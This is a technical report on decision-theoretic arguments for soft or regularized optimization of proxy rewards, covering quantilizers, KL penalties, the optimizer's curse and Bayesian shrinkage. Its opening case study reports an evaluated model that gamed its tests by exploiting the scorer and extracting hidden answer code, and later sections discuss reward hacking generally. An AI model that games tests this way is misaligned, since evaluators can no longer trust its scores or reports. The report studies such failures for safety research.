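# Why Optimize Softly? Decision-Theoretic Arguments for Regularized Optimization of Uncertain Proxy Rewards

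## Proxy rewards, soft choice rules and what a justification must show

Designers of an artificial agent can seldom write down everything they want from it. Instead, they have it choose actions by a proxy reward, a quantity they can measure or learn, such as a test score or a rating by a model of human preferences. In soft optimization, also called mild or regularized optimization, the agent optimizes the proxy only partially, and a penalty, a cap or an early stop keeps it close to behaviour the designers already trust. Language-model developers do this routinely. Whether they have good reason to is a question for decision theory, and the practice has no obvious place in the standard theory of rational choice.

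V is the true value of an action to the designers, which nobody observes directly. U is the proxy reward, the estimate of V that the agent optimizes. The difference c = U − V is the overestimate. The base distribution b is a trusted distribution over actions, such as what people would do or what a model does before anyone tunes it. If c were the same for every action, it would do no harm, because U and V would rank the actions alike. It becomes a problem when c varies across actions, and the problem is worst when c is largest where U is highest.

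### An exploited scorer

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as the estimated time people need for tasks that an agent completes half the time. The model often passed tasks by cheating. In one case it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same agent software.

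Let U be 1 when the scorer records a pass, and V be 1 when the model has solved the task within the rules. A successful cheat then has U = 1, V = 0 and c = 1. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it treats cheating attempts. Its standard method counts them as failures and gives about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these numbers robust.

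The case shows how far a carefully built proxy can diverge from its target when a capable system pursues the proxy. It is not evidence that a softer optimizer would have cheated less, because METR was measuring a finished model.

### How a proxy and its goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. As the agent optimizes the proxy U harder, the true reward V rises at first, then declines past a critical point. The paper gives the example of an exam, where scores normally track knowledge, but a student with strong enough incentives may cheat, which raises the score without teaching the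 student anything. In this report, "Goodhart effect" means this initial rise and later fall in V as optimization of U increases.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define reward hacking as occurring when an agent that optimizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base behaviour would have. The two tests can disagree, because an agent may be well past its peak in V and still do better than b.

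Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define the effect more broadly, as any case in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and they distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise.
- **Extremal.** The relationship held in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limits.
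- **Causal.** Somebody acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades has changed the measure and taught nobody anything.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy. The standard story is of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

METR's examples look most like the causal kind, though METR does not classify them. The distinction matters because regressional error alone is a weak reason for restraint. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, with normally distributed noise, an action with a very high U has a V that is predictably lower than U but still above average, so the agent should still take the top-scoring action. The other mechanisms can make that action bad. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the four tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, regressional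 first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If that is right, a proxy that works well under weak optimization may still fail under stronger optimization.

### The soft rules

Suppose an agent must choose among four actions, A, B, C and D. The base distribution b gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01, and their proxy scores U are 0, 1, 2 and 6. People almost never do D, but its score is three times the next highest. We can't tell from b and U alone whether D is a brilliant idea or exploits a flaw in the proxy, as reading the answer out of hidden source code would.

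A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of taking each action. With a single situation a policy is just a distribution p over the four actions. To keep p near b one needs a measure of distance, and the most common is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the two:

KL(p‖b) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/b(a))

It is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise. An agent that always takes D has a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6. The penalized objective is then

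E_p[U] − τ·KL(p‖b),

where τ, the penalty weight, is the price of departing from b. This is the objective that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse as a widely used recipe for fine-tuning language models, with the pretrained model as b and a learned reward as U.

Its maximizer has a closed form, the Gibbs rule. Define

g(a) = b(a)·exp(U(a)/τ) / Z,

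where Z is the sum of b(a)·exp(U(a)/τ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(a) = τ·log(g(a)/b(a)) + τ·log Z. Substitute this for U in the objective. The terms in b cancel, which leaves

E_p[U] − τ·KL(p‖b) = τ·log Z − τ·KL(p‖g).

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The second is a penalty that is zero only when p = g, so g is the unique best choice and the best attainable value is τ·log Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) reaches the same distribution by treating the penalty as a measure of the computation needed to make a decision.

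For the four actions at τ = 1, the products b·exp(U) are 0.50, 0.82, 1.40 and 4.03. Dividing by their sum, 6.75, gives probabilities of about 0.07, 0.12, 0.21 and 0.60. At τ = 2 the probabilities are about 0.29, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.12, so doubling τ takes D from the most likely action to the least likely. As τ grows without limit, the probabilities approach b, and as τ approaches 0, the probability of D approaches 1.

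Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the q-quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as choosing a random action from the top fraction of a distribution sorted by expected utility. As Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the quantilizer takes actions from the top of the ranking down until their total base probability reaches q. Each of these actions gets its base probability divided by q, except the last, which gets whatever probability remains. In the example, D and C together hold exactly 0.20 of b, so the 0.2-quantilizer puts 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 on D and 0.19/0.2 = 0.95 on C. A 0.1-quantilizer puts 0.10 on D and the remaining 0.90 on C. At q = 1 the agent imitates b, and as q shrinks towards 0 it maximizes U among the actions that b allows.

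A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under b, however large U is, and Taylor's guarantee on expected cost depends on this cap. If D's score rose from 6 to 60, the 0.2-quantilizer would still choose D one time in twenty, while the Gibbs rule at either τ would choose it almost always.

A third rule replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, the variance under b of the ratio p/b:

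χ²(p‖b) = E_p[p(a)/b(a) − 1]

Always taking D gives 99 on this measure. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL penalty on an action grows linearly with the log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially, so it penalizes actions that b almost never takes much more heavily. They subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, but subtracting a multiple of χ² itself is easier to calculate by hand. With a weight of one half, the best distribution for the four actions is b(a)·(1 + U(a) − 0.74), where 0.74 is the average score under b. For a given b(a), the probability of an action increases linearly with U(a), whereas under the Gibbs rule it increases exponentially. D gets probability 0.06.

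The last approach uses early stopping instead of a penalty term. The agent starts at b and improves its score step by step until the designers stop it, for instance once KL(p‖b) reaches a set threshold. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at such a threshold. Theory partly explains this. Among all distributions with a given KL divergence from b, the one with the highest expected U is a Gibbs rule, because any rival with the same divergence and a higher score would also beat it on the penalized objective. A real training run that stops at that divergence may still end at a different distribution.

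| Rule | A | B | C | D | Expected U | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Gibbs rule, τ = 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight ½ | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.9 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Gibbs rule, τ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 4.12 | 2.21 | 35 |
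| Plain maximization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4.61 | 99 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same proxy score, but the chi-squared rule puts half as much probability on D. Whether that is an improvement depends on what D is.

Most agents act many times in a row, which makes it less obvious what to compare with b. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the first three steps have weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. A policy's discounted reward is the average reward under its occupancy measure, so the one-shot formulas carry over with occupancy measures in place of p and b. This matters because small differences in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy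 at each step and yet bring the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the actions alone barely reflects the difference, while a penalty on occupancy does reflect it.

### What a justification must show

Expected-utility theory poses a problem for all of these rules. Suppose the agent has beliefs about V and wants V to be as high as possible on average. The expected value of a policy p is Σ p(a)·E[V(a)]. This is a weighted average of the actions' expected values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Some single action is therefore always at least as good as any mixture. The same holds over many steps, where, as Karwowski and colleagues note, there is always an optimal policy that never randomizes.

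Suppose the scores of A, B and C in the four-action example are accurate. If the agent expects D to be overrated by 3, D is worth 3, and the agent should take D every time. The 0.2-quantilizer would average only 2.05. If the agent expects D to be overrated by 5, D is worth 1, and the agent should take C every time for a value of 2. The quantilizer would average 1.95, which is slightly worse. The quantilizer does better than the maximizer when the agent takes U at face value and is badly wrong. If D's true value is −94, for example, the maximizer gets −94 and the quantilizer averages −2.8. An agent that knew D's true value would take C and get 2.

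The defence of soft rules therefore has to start from something about the proxy's error that the agent does not know or cannot include in its expectations. The informal defence is that an agent must optimize harder to find a hack than to find the behaviour its designers wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports this intuition but rejects a uniform limit on optimization, on the ground that it restricts the agent's planning everywhere and reduces performance too much. For example, if U happens to be exact, the 0.2-quantilizer gives up 3.8 of the 6 available points.

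Arguments for soft optimization often run together three questions that have separate answers.

Whether the agent should discount high scores is a question about belief. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), and a sensible agent corrects for this. But once it has replaced U with its best estimate of V, it can go back to maximizing, so a discount alone does not yield a soft rule.

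An argument for staying near b needs a premise about where the proxy is reliable, for instance that c is small on average over the actions b usually takes. It also needs a trustworthy b, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such distributions would come from. Staying near b does not by itself require choosing at random. An agent could score each action by U(a) + τ·log b(a) and take the one with the highest score. At τ = 2 it would pick C every time.

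*Embedded Agency* describes a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, while a hard optimizer may end up choosing only among bad apples. This is a good reason to avoid a selection method that favours rotten apples, but a weaker reason to randomize, since an agent with any idea of which apples are sound could take one of those. To justify the quantilizer's split of 0.95 on C and 0.05 on D, one has to explain why it is better than choosing either C or D for certain, and no single set of beliefs about V can make it better than both.

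## The optimizer's curse and Bayesian correction of high estimates

Suppose a proxy U is noisy but unbiased, so that the overestimate c averages zero for every action. An agent that takes the action with the highest U should still expect the result to fall short of its score, because overestimated actions are more likely to rank first. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and proposed a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The agent therefore has a reason to distrust high scores even within standard decision theory.

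### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the true values of n options and U₁, …, Uₙ the estimates. The estimates are unbiased if, whatever the true values are, each Uᵢ averages out to Vᵢ over the possible errors. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate; call it k. Let m be the option that is in fact the best. Then

U_k − V_k ≥ U_m − V_k ≥ U_m − V_m.

The first step holds because the agent picked k for having the highest estimate, so U_k is at least U_m. The second holds because m is the best option, so V_m is at least V_k. The true values alone determine which option is m, so U_m − V_m averages zero over the errors. U_k − V_k therefore averages at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that the average is zero only if the agent is certain to pick m. The proof does not assume that the errors are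 normal or independent.

Smith and Winkler define post-decision surprise as the value the agent eventually gets minus the estimate it acted on. A negative surprise is a disappointment, and in this report's notation the expected disappointment is the average c of the chosen option.

In their first example, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average highest estimate is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For n options with normal errors, this average is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations, or about 5.3 for a million options, so it grows slowly as the search widens, but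 the bound does not hold for heavy-tailed errors.

Equal options are the worst case, since even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. In another example the three true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ. The 2006 paper printed wrong numbers for this case because of a mistake in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced them:

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best option |
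|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original figure at Δ = 1 was 0.22. The corrected figure means that an agent can pick the right option nearly three-quarters of the time and still overrate its pick by half a standard deviation.

Errors that all the options share don't cause the optimizer's curse. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen one is too high by 0.5 on average. That average is zero if the two estimates always err in the same direction, and 1 if they always err in opposite directions. A practical case from Smith and Winkler is a set of plans for developing an oil field, which may all rest on one estimate of how much oil is there.

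### Overrating the winner and picking the wrong one

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study firms that try several versions of something in a randomized experiment and then deploy the best performer. They split the disappointment into two parts:

U_k − V_k = (U_k − V_m) + (V_m − V_k).

The last term is the regret, the value lost by deploying k when m was available. It depends only on which option the firm chose, so a correction that lowers the estimates without changing the choice cannot reduce it. In Smith and Winkler's first example, the regret is zero whichever option the agent picks, and the whole 0.85 is forecasting error.

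In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the treatment with the highest uncorrected average gave the lowest regret wherever the treatments differed, because it uses all the data to choose. They recommend cross-fitting to remove bias among similar treatments, using one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. No method did best on all seven of their criteria. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, also attributes the problem to the forecast. The optimizer is not necessarily making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic.

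A wrong forecast can still do harm when the agent compares its highest-ranked option with one it didn't rank. A firm may deploy a new option whose real advantage doesn't cover the cost of switching, and an agent may carry out its highest-ranked plan when doing nothing would have been better. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which every policy has a true payoff of zero, yet a fitted model predicts a positive payoff for the policy chosen using that model.

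The error also spreads when an agent builds one estimate on another. Gelman describes a 2007 paper he wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu about decision trees where someone picks the better of two options at each of many branches, then averages the branches to value the whole tree. Averaging doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate for every branch is biased upwards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, has the same flaw because it estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimated value available in the next state, so the overestimate enters at every update. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the action and the other to value it.

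### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is for the agent to use Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution over the values of options of this kind. This doesn't require a second set of estimates.

Suppose that before seeing any estimate the agent believes V is normal with mean μ and variance s², and that U equals V plus normal error with variance σ². Given U, the probability density of V is proportional to

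exp(−(V − μ)²/(2s²) − (U − V)²/(2σ²)).

The exponent is quadratic in V, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean is the value of V at which the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − μ)/s² = (U − V)/σ², which rearranges to

posterior mean = μ + w·(U − μ), where w = s²/(s² + σ²).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, close to 1 when the measurement is precise compared with the natural spread of values and close to 0 when the measurement is mostly noise. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

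If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, an option with an estimate of 3 and error variance 4 has w = 0.2 and a posterior mean of 0.6. A second option with an estimate of 1 and error variance 0.25 has w = 0.8 and a posterior mean of 0.8, so the agent should choose it. An agent that went by the raw estimates would choose the first option, expect 3 and get 0.6 on average.

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. The estimates determine which option the agent picks, so once they are known, the expected value of that option is its posterior mean. The difference between its true value and its posterior mean therefore averages zero for each possible set of estimates, and hence overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also argues that no other rule based on the same estimates does better on average, because the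 option it picks has a posterior mean that is no higher.

One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted numbers are also estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again. But the adjusted numbers are posterior means, which are right on average given the estimates the agent has seen, while raw estimates are right on average only for a fixed true value. Since the agent chooses after seeing the estimates, picking the highest posterior mean introduces no new bias.

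### When shrinkage changes the choice

In the worked example, the ranking reversed because the two error variances differed. If all the options have the same prior and the same error variance, they also have the same w. The posterior mean μ + w·(U − μ) then rises with U, so the option with the highest score still ranks first. In this case, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing which option it chooses.

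This result holds for any prior the options share, not only a normal one, as long as the errors are normal with a common variance σ². The slope of the posterior mean as a function of U then equals the posterior variance of V divided by σ², which is never negative, so a higher score never lowers the expected value. A very high score can imply a lower expected value than a moderately high one only if the errors violate this assumption, for example by being heavy-tailed.

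A comment on the same post gives an example where the highest estimate is a bad choice because the estimates are unequally reliable. Each of ten boxes of gold coins is labeled with an estimate of its contents and the number of sides on the two dice whose difference was added as noise. The first box has an estimate of 50 and one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have twenty-sided dice and estimates of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, but all nine hold 45 coins. Choosing the box with the highest estimate, 60, therefore yields 5 fewer coins than choosing the first box.

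For soft optimization, it matters whether the poorly measured options are also far from the base distribution b, and often they are. Suppose the designers in the four-action example learned U by averaging 100 noisy ratings of actions drawn from b, with 50 ratings of A, 30 of B, 19 of C and one of D. Let each rating have an error variance of 20, and let the prior for every action have mean 0 and variance 1.

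| Action | Ratings | Score U | Error variance | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| C | 19 | 2 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 20 | 0.29 |

D falls from first place to third, and the agent takes C. The agent stays near b, even though nothing penalizes it for leaving, because b determined where the data came from. D would keep its lead if the error variance of a single rating were below about 2.4.

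The resemblance to a KL penalty is limited, though. The agent takes C every time, whereas the quantilizer randomizes between C and D. The discount also depends on the number of ratings, which b influences only indirectly. If the designers collect another thousand ratings of D and the average stays at 6, D's posterior mean rises to about 5.9 and the agent should always take it. A KL penalty would still penalize D exactly as much as before, since b still gives it a probability of 0.01. So the optimizer's curse supports discounting badly measured options, but it supports staying near b only where reliability falls with distance from b, and even there the discount should vanish as evidence comes in.

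All of this assumes that c averages zero for each action, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as regressional error. If D gets its score by fooling the raters, the extra thousand ratings will confirm the inflated 6 and make the agent more confident in a mistake. Shrinkage doesn't protect against that, and it is harder to say whether a fuller Bayesian model could.

### Where the prior comes from

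Even under its own assumptions, the correction is only as good as the prior. Ben-Haim (2019) accepts in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse, but asks where the agent is supposed to get the probability distributions.

An agent whose prior is too wide corrects its estimates too little. Suppose three options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimates have error variance 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.20, while the true value of that option averages 0.60. An agent with the right prior expects 0.60. An agent that takes the true values to have variance 4 uses w = 0.8 and expects 0.96, so it removes less than half of the bias. Both agents pick the same option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that this is the usual direction of error, since people who know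 little about the options tend to adopt priors that are too wide.

The empirical Bayes approach estimates the prior from the options themselves. In the example, the estimates for the nine noisy boxes average 48.6 and have a sample variance of about 72. Noise from the two twenty-sided dice accounts for 66.5 of that, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes, so w is about 0.07. The box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, just under the reliable 50, so the agent takes the reliable box without being told how many coins boxes usually hold. But a sample variance from only nine boxes is imprecise. If it had come out at 100, the same arithmetic would have valued the box marked 60 at 52, and the agent would have taken it.

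According to *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022), as data accumulate, the regret from selecting options by empirical Bayes converges to zero faster than the error in the estimated values. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) constructs confidence intervals without a prior that remain valid given which option won. These intervals correct the forecast of the winner's value but do not change which option is chosen.

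Researchers at Meta have tried to make the choice of prior matter less. The company runs many randomized experiments on product changes and launches those with good enough results, so its estimates for launched changes tend to be too high. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove that an analyst with the right prior can ignore the launch rule when each experiment tests a different change. The proof fails if a team tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successes, because the true effect is the same in every test and the selection only favors lucky data.

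The longer version of the paper by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) reports simulations with a wrong prior. Ordinary shrinkage, which uses one prior variance for all experiments, performs worse as the true average effect moves away from the assumed one. When the true effects are very heavy-tailed, it can do worse than no correction. It also shrinks too much when the launch decision depended on a second, correlated measure that the analysis leaves out.

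Their hybrid method lets the prior variance grow with the estimate. With a prior mean of 0, it replaces s² with (U² + s²)/4, so a large estimate counts as evidence that large effects occur, and the correction shrinks toward zero as U grows. Mudd and colleagues tested the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, treating the second result as the truth. The mean absolute error was 1.280 thousandths for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid, which is 21% lower than for the raw estimates. The replications used to measure these errors were themselves noisy.

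In the worked example, the hybrid rule shrinks the estimate of 3 to 1.15 and the estimate of 1 to 0.67, so the noisy option ranks first again. Ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 30 with error variance 4 to 6, while the hybrid reduces it only to 29.5. This is sensible at Meta, because the errors come from random sampling, their size is known, and a result far outside the noise probably reflects a real effect. The designers of a proxy reward usually don't know this much about its errors. If extreme scores come mostly from exploits, the hybrid rule barely corrects the scores that most need correcting.

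## Does modelling uncertainty about values make maximization safe?

Shrinkage fails against exploits because its model of the error leaves them out. The obvious remedy is to put them in, along with everything else the designers don't know about V, and let the agent maximize the result. If that works, soft optimization is unnecessary. The argument has four premises:

1. The designers want V to be as high as possible on average.
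2. The agent has a joint probability distribution over V and everything it observes, including U.
3. The distribution is correct, so for each U the agent might observe, V really does vary as the agent expects.
4. The agent can calculate E[V(a)|U], the expected true value of each action given U, and can find the action for which it is highest.

It follows that no rule using the same observations does better on average, and that the agent's forecast of its own result is right on average. The proof is the one that removed the optimizer's curse, and *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, puts the claim about forecasts in general form. If f(U, a) stands for E[V(a)|U] and a*(U) for the action that maximizes it, then

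E[f(U, a*(U))] = E[V(a*(U))].

The left side is what the agent forecasts and the right side is what it gets. The proof doesn't require errors to be normally distributed or to average zero, so it also covers exploits, provided the agent's distribution includes them.

Suppose V has mean 0 and variance 1, and for 99% of actions the score is V plus normal error with variance 1. The other 1% exploit the scorer. Their scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 20, and their true values average 0.

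| Score U | Probability of an exploit | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.82 |
| 5 | 48% | 1.30 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.19 |

An agent with these beliefs prefers a score of 4 to a score of 6. It is still maximizing and would take the same action every time, even though its preference for the lower score looks like restraint.

The AISC team found the same pattern in several numerical examples. In one, V and the error both came from a family of distributions with an adjustable tail. E[V|U] grew without limit unless the error's tail was both heavier than V's and at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's. In another, each action's error was normal with a random standard deviation. A very high score then mostly indicated a large standard deviation, and E[V|U] fell back towards the prior mean of 0.

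The curve can also turn down in the middle. The team drew errors that clustered tightly around −1, 0 and 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.45 probably means a true value near 0.45 and almost no error, while a score of 0.55 probably means a true value near −0.45 and an error near 1. An agent that knew about the three clusters would handle this correctly, unlike a rule that merely avoided the highest scores.

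### What correct beliefs require

The results in the table depend on the agent's estimate that 1% of actions are exploits. If it estimated one in a million instead, it would give the action with a score of 6 an expected value of 3.0 and take it, although the action is worth 0.19 on average.

The AISC team doubts that a real agent could have the distribution the proof requires. Good priors are hard to specify, and exact updating often takes too much computation. The actions that look best also tend to be very different from those whose true value the designers have measured, so the agent has to rely on its prior where it optimizes hardest. The team's best guess is that the prior must contain everything the designers know about where the relationship between U and V might fail, but they say they are confused about what would make such a prior correct.

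In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski takes the objection further and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional error, the ordinary noise behind the optimizer's curse. The proof of that claim shows only that the agent will not be disappointed on average according to its own prior. If the prior is wrong, the agent's estimates can be repeatedly too high, and updating may not correct them.

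Demski argues that the agent needs calibration, meaning that no systematic correction would improve its estimates. Suppose that options the agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice and lower its estimates for them, after which its top choices might have values around 0.989. Bayesian updating does not in general guarantee calibration. Calibration also comes from experience, so an agent that has rarely met extreme scores has had little chance to learn how wrong they are.

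A Bayesian agent is guaranteed to become calibrated if its prior includes the truth. This is the realizability assumption, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. *Embedded Agency* explains why it is doubtful for any real agent: an agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may never settle, and may keep swinging between hypotheses that are all wrong. (Tempered updating, which a later section covers, is one response.)

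The AISC team describes the result as a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent should maximize E[V|U] under the ideal distribution, but it has only an estimate of that distribution, so it still maximizes a proxy for the right objective, as it would by maximizing U directly. It could model the errors in its own beliefs, but that model would also be an estimate, as would any model of that model's errors. The team suspects that these higher levels add little, because a second model would help only if the agent's first estimate failed to reflect everything it knows.

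Bayesian correction can still help despite the regress, since the second proxy may be much closer to V than the first. But the proof that softness can't help no longer applies, because it assumes an agent with the ideal distribution and doesn't establish which rule is best for an agent with an estimate. The AISC team turned to soft optimizers for this reason, though it had not finished testing whether they beat plain maximization of an estimated E[V|U].

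### Averaging wrong rewards

Demski argues that a weighted average of slightly wrong rewards is itself a slightly wrong reward. This is an objection to the idea that the prior can be inexact as long as it is broad, with reasonable weight on every reward the designers might turn out to want. The average may withstand more optimization before it breaks, but it is still the same kind of proxy.

Even if one of the candidates is exactly right, the average may not protect it. Suppose the agent considers three candidate rewards, with weights 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is the true one. Doing nothing pays 0 under all three. Another action pays −1 under the true reward and 1 under each of the others, so its expected value is

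0.4·(−1) + 0.35·1 + 0.25·1 = 0.2.

The agent takes the action, and the designers get −1, even though the true reward had the largest weight. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the true reward needs a weight above one half before it has any guaranteed influence. If its weight is 0.6, the agent would refuse any action worth less than −0.67 to the designers, including this one, because even a payoff of 1 under every other candidate couldn't make up for the loss. If payoffs have no upper limit, a candidate with a weight of 0.01 can determine the choice by assigning 1,000 to an action the others rate at −1.

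The choice in this example is rational if the weights are accurate probabilities, because the agent then wins more often than it loses and gains 0.2 on average over many such choices. The objection is therefore another form of the doubt about the prior. It is strongest for an agent that will face the choice only once, with weights that somebody assigned because they looked reasonable.

Demski expects harder optimization to make such conflicts more common. Candidates that fit the same human feedback will agree about plans similar to the ones people have judged, but disagree more about unusual plans. Unusual plans also far outnumber familiar ones, so a powerful search is likely to find some that score extremely well under most candidates and terribly under one.

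Stuart Armstrong, whose claim to have beaten Goodhart's law prompted *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, accepts in the essay's comments that realizability is necessary. He wants to define human preferences as the output of a specified procedure for constructing them, so that the right answer is among the candidates by definition, although the set of candidates has to be enormous. He also argues that the agent doesn't need to foresee every future problem, only to have preferences that would let it recognize a problem when it meets one.

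His third point is that the one-half threshold holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. People's values may be fragile, with steep losses when some key ingredient disappears. In the example, if the risky action's true reward in the bad case were −10, its expected value would be −3.4 and the agent would refuse. Any loss greater than 1.5 would lead it to refuse. The agent still maximizes expected reward, but the designers have given it some information about the structure of their values.

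Armstrong develops the idea in *All I know is Goodhart*. Suppose the designers want nails, and the proxy counts pieces of metal. If the agent knows only that the proxy could be wrong in either direction, it has to take seriously a mirror image of the true reward, which is twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails. The two rewards average out to the proxy, so an agent that weighted them equally should maximize the proxy. But nobody believes the designers want the mirror image. Anyone who fears that maximizing the proxy would end badly already knows something about V, and the agent can use that knowledge.

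Demski agreed that extra assumptions would help but was reluctant to make them about resources, and neither of them claimed to have fully solved the problem. Demski also mentioned replacing the weighted average with a weighted product, in which each candidate's payoff is raised to the power of its weight. A payoff of zero under any candidate then makes the whole product zero. If the designers add 1 to every payoff in the example, the risky action's payoffs become 0, 2 and 2, with a product of 0, and the payoffs for doing nothing become 1, 1 and 1, with a product of 1, so the agent does nothing. But the result depends on where the designers set zero. If they add 3 instead of 1, the risky action scores 3.03 and doing nothing scores 3, so the agent takes the risky action.

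Another commenter argued that an agent with several plausible rewards would ask its overseers before doing anything that one of them rated as very bad. Demski accepted this up to a point, but noted that asking uses resources, so the agent will eventually have candidate rewards left that no question worth asking can separate. It will then maximize their average. The same commenter suggested that the true reward needn't be among the candidates, as long as some candidate rates as bad everything the true reward would rate as bad. But this works only if the agent rules out any action that a single candidate rates as bad, and maximizing an average does not do that.

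### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built an agent along these lines. It doesn't take the reward its designers wrote as a definition of what they want. Instead it assumes that they wrote a reward that produced good behaviour in the settings they had in mind, and works backwards. If V̄(U) is the average true reward that an agent optimizing U would earn in the training setting, the probability that designers with true reward V would write U is proportional to

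exp(k·V̄(U)),

where k measures how good they are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over V. For each candidate V, the agent has to divide by the sum of this expression over every proxy the designers could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so the paper approximates the sum. One of its approximations amounts to pretending that the agent saw about k demonstrations of the behaviour U produces in training.

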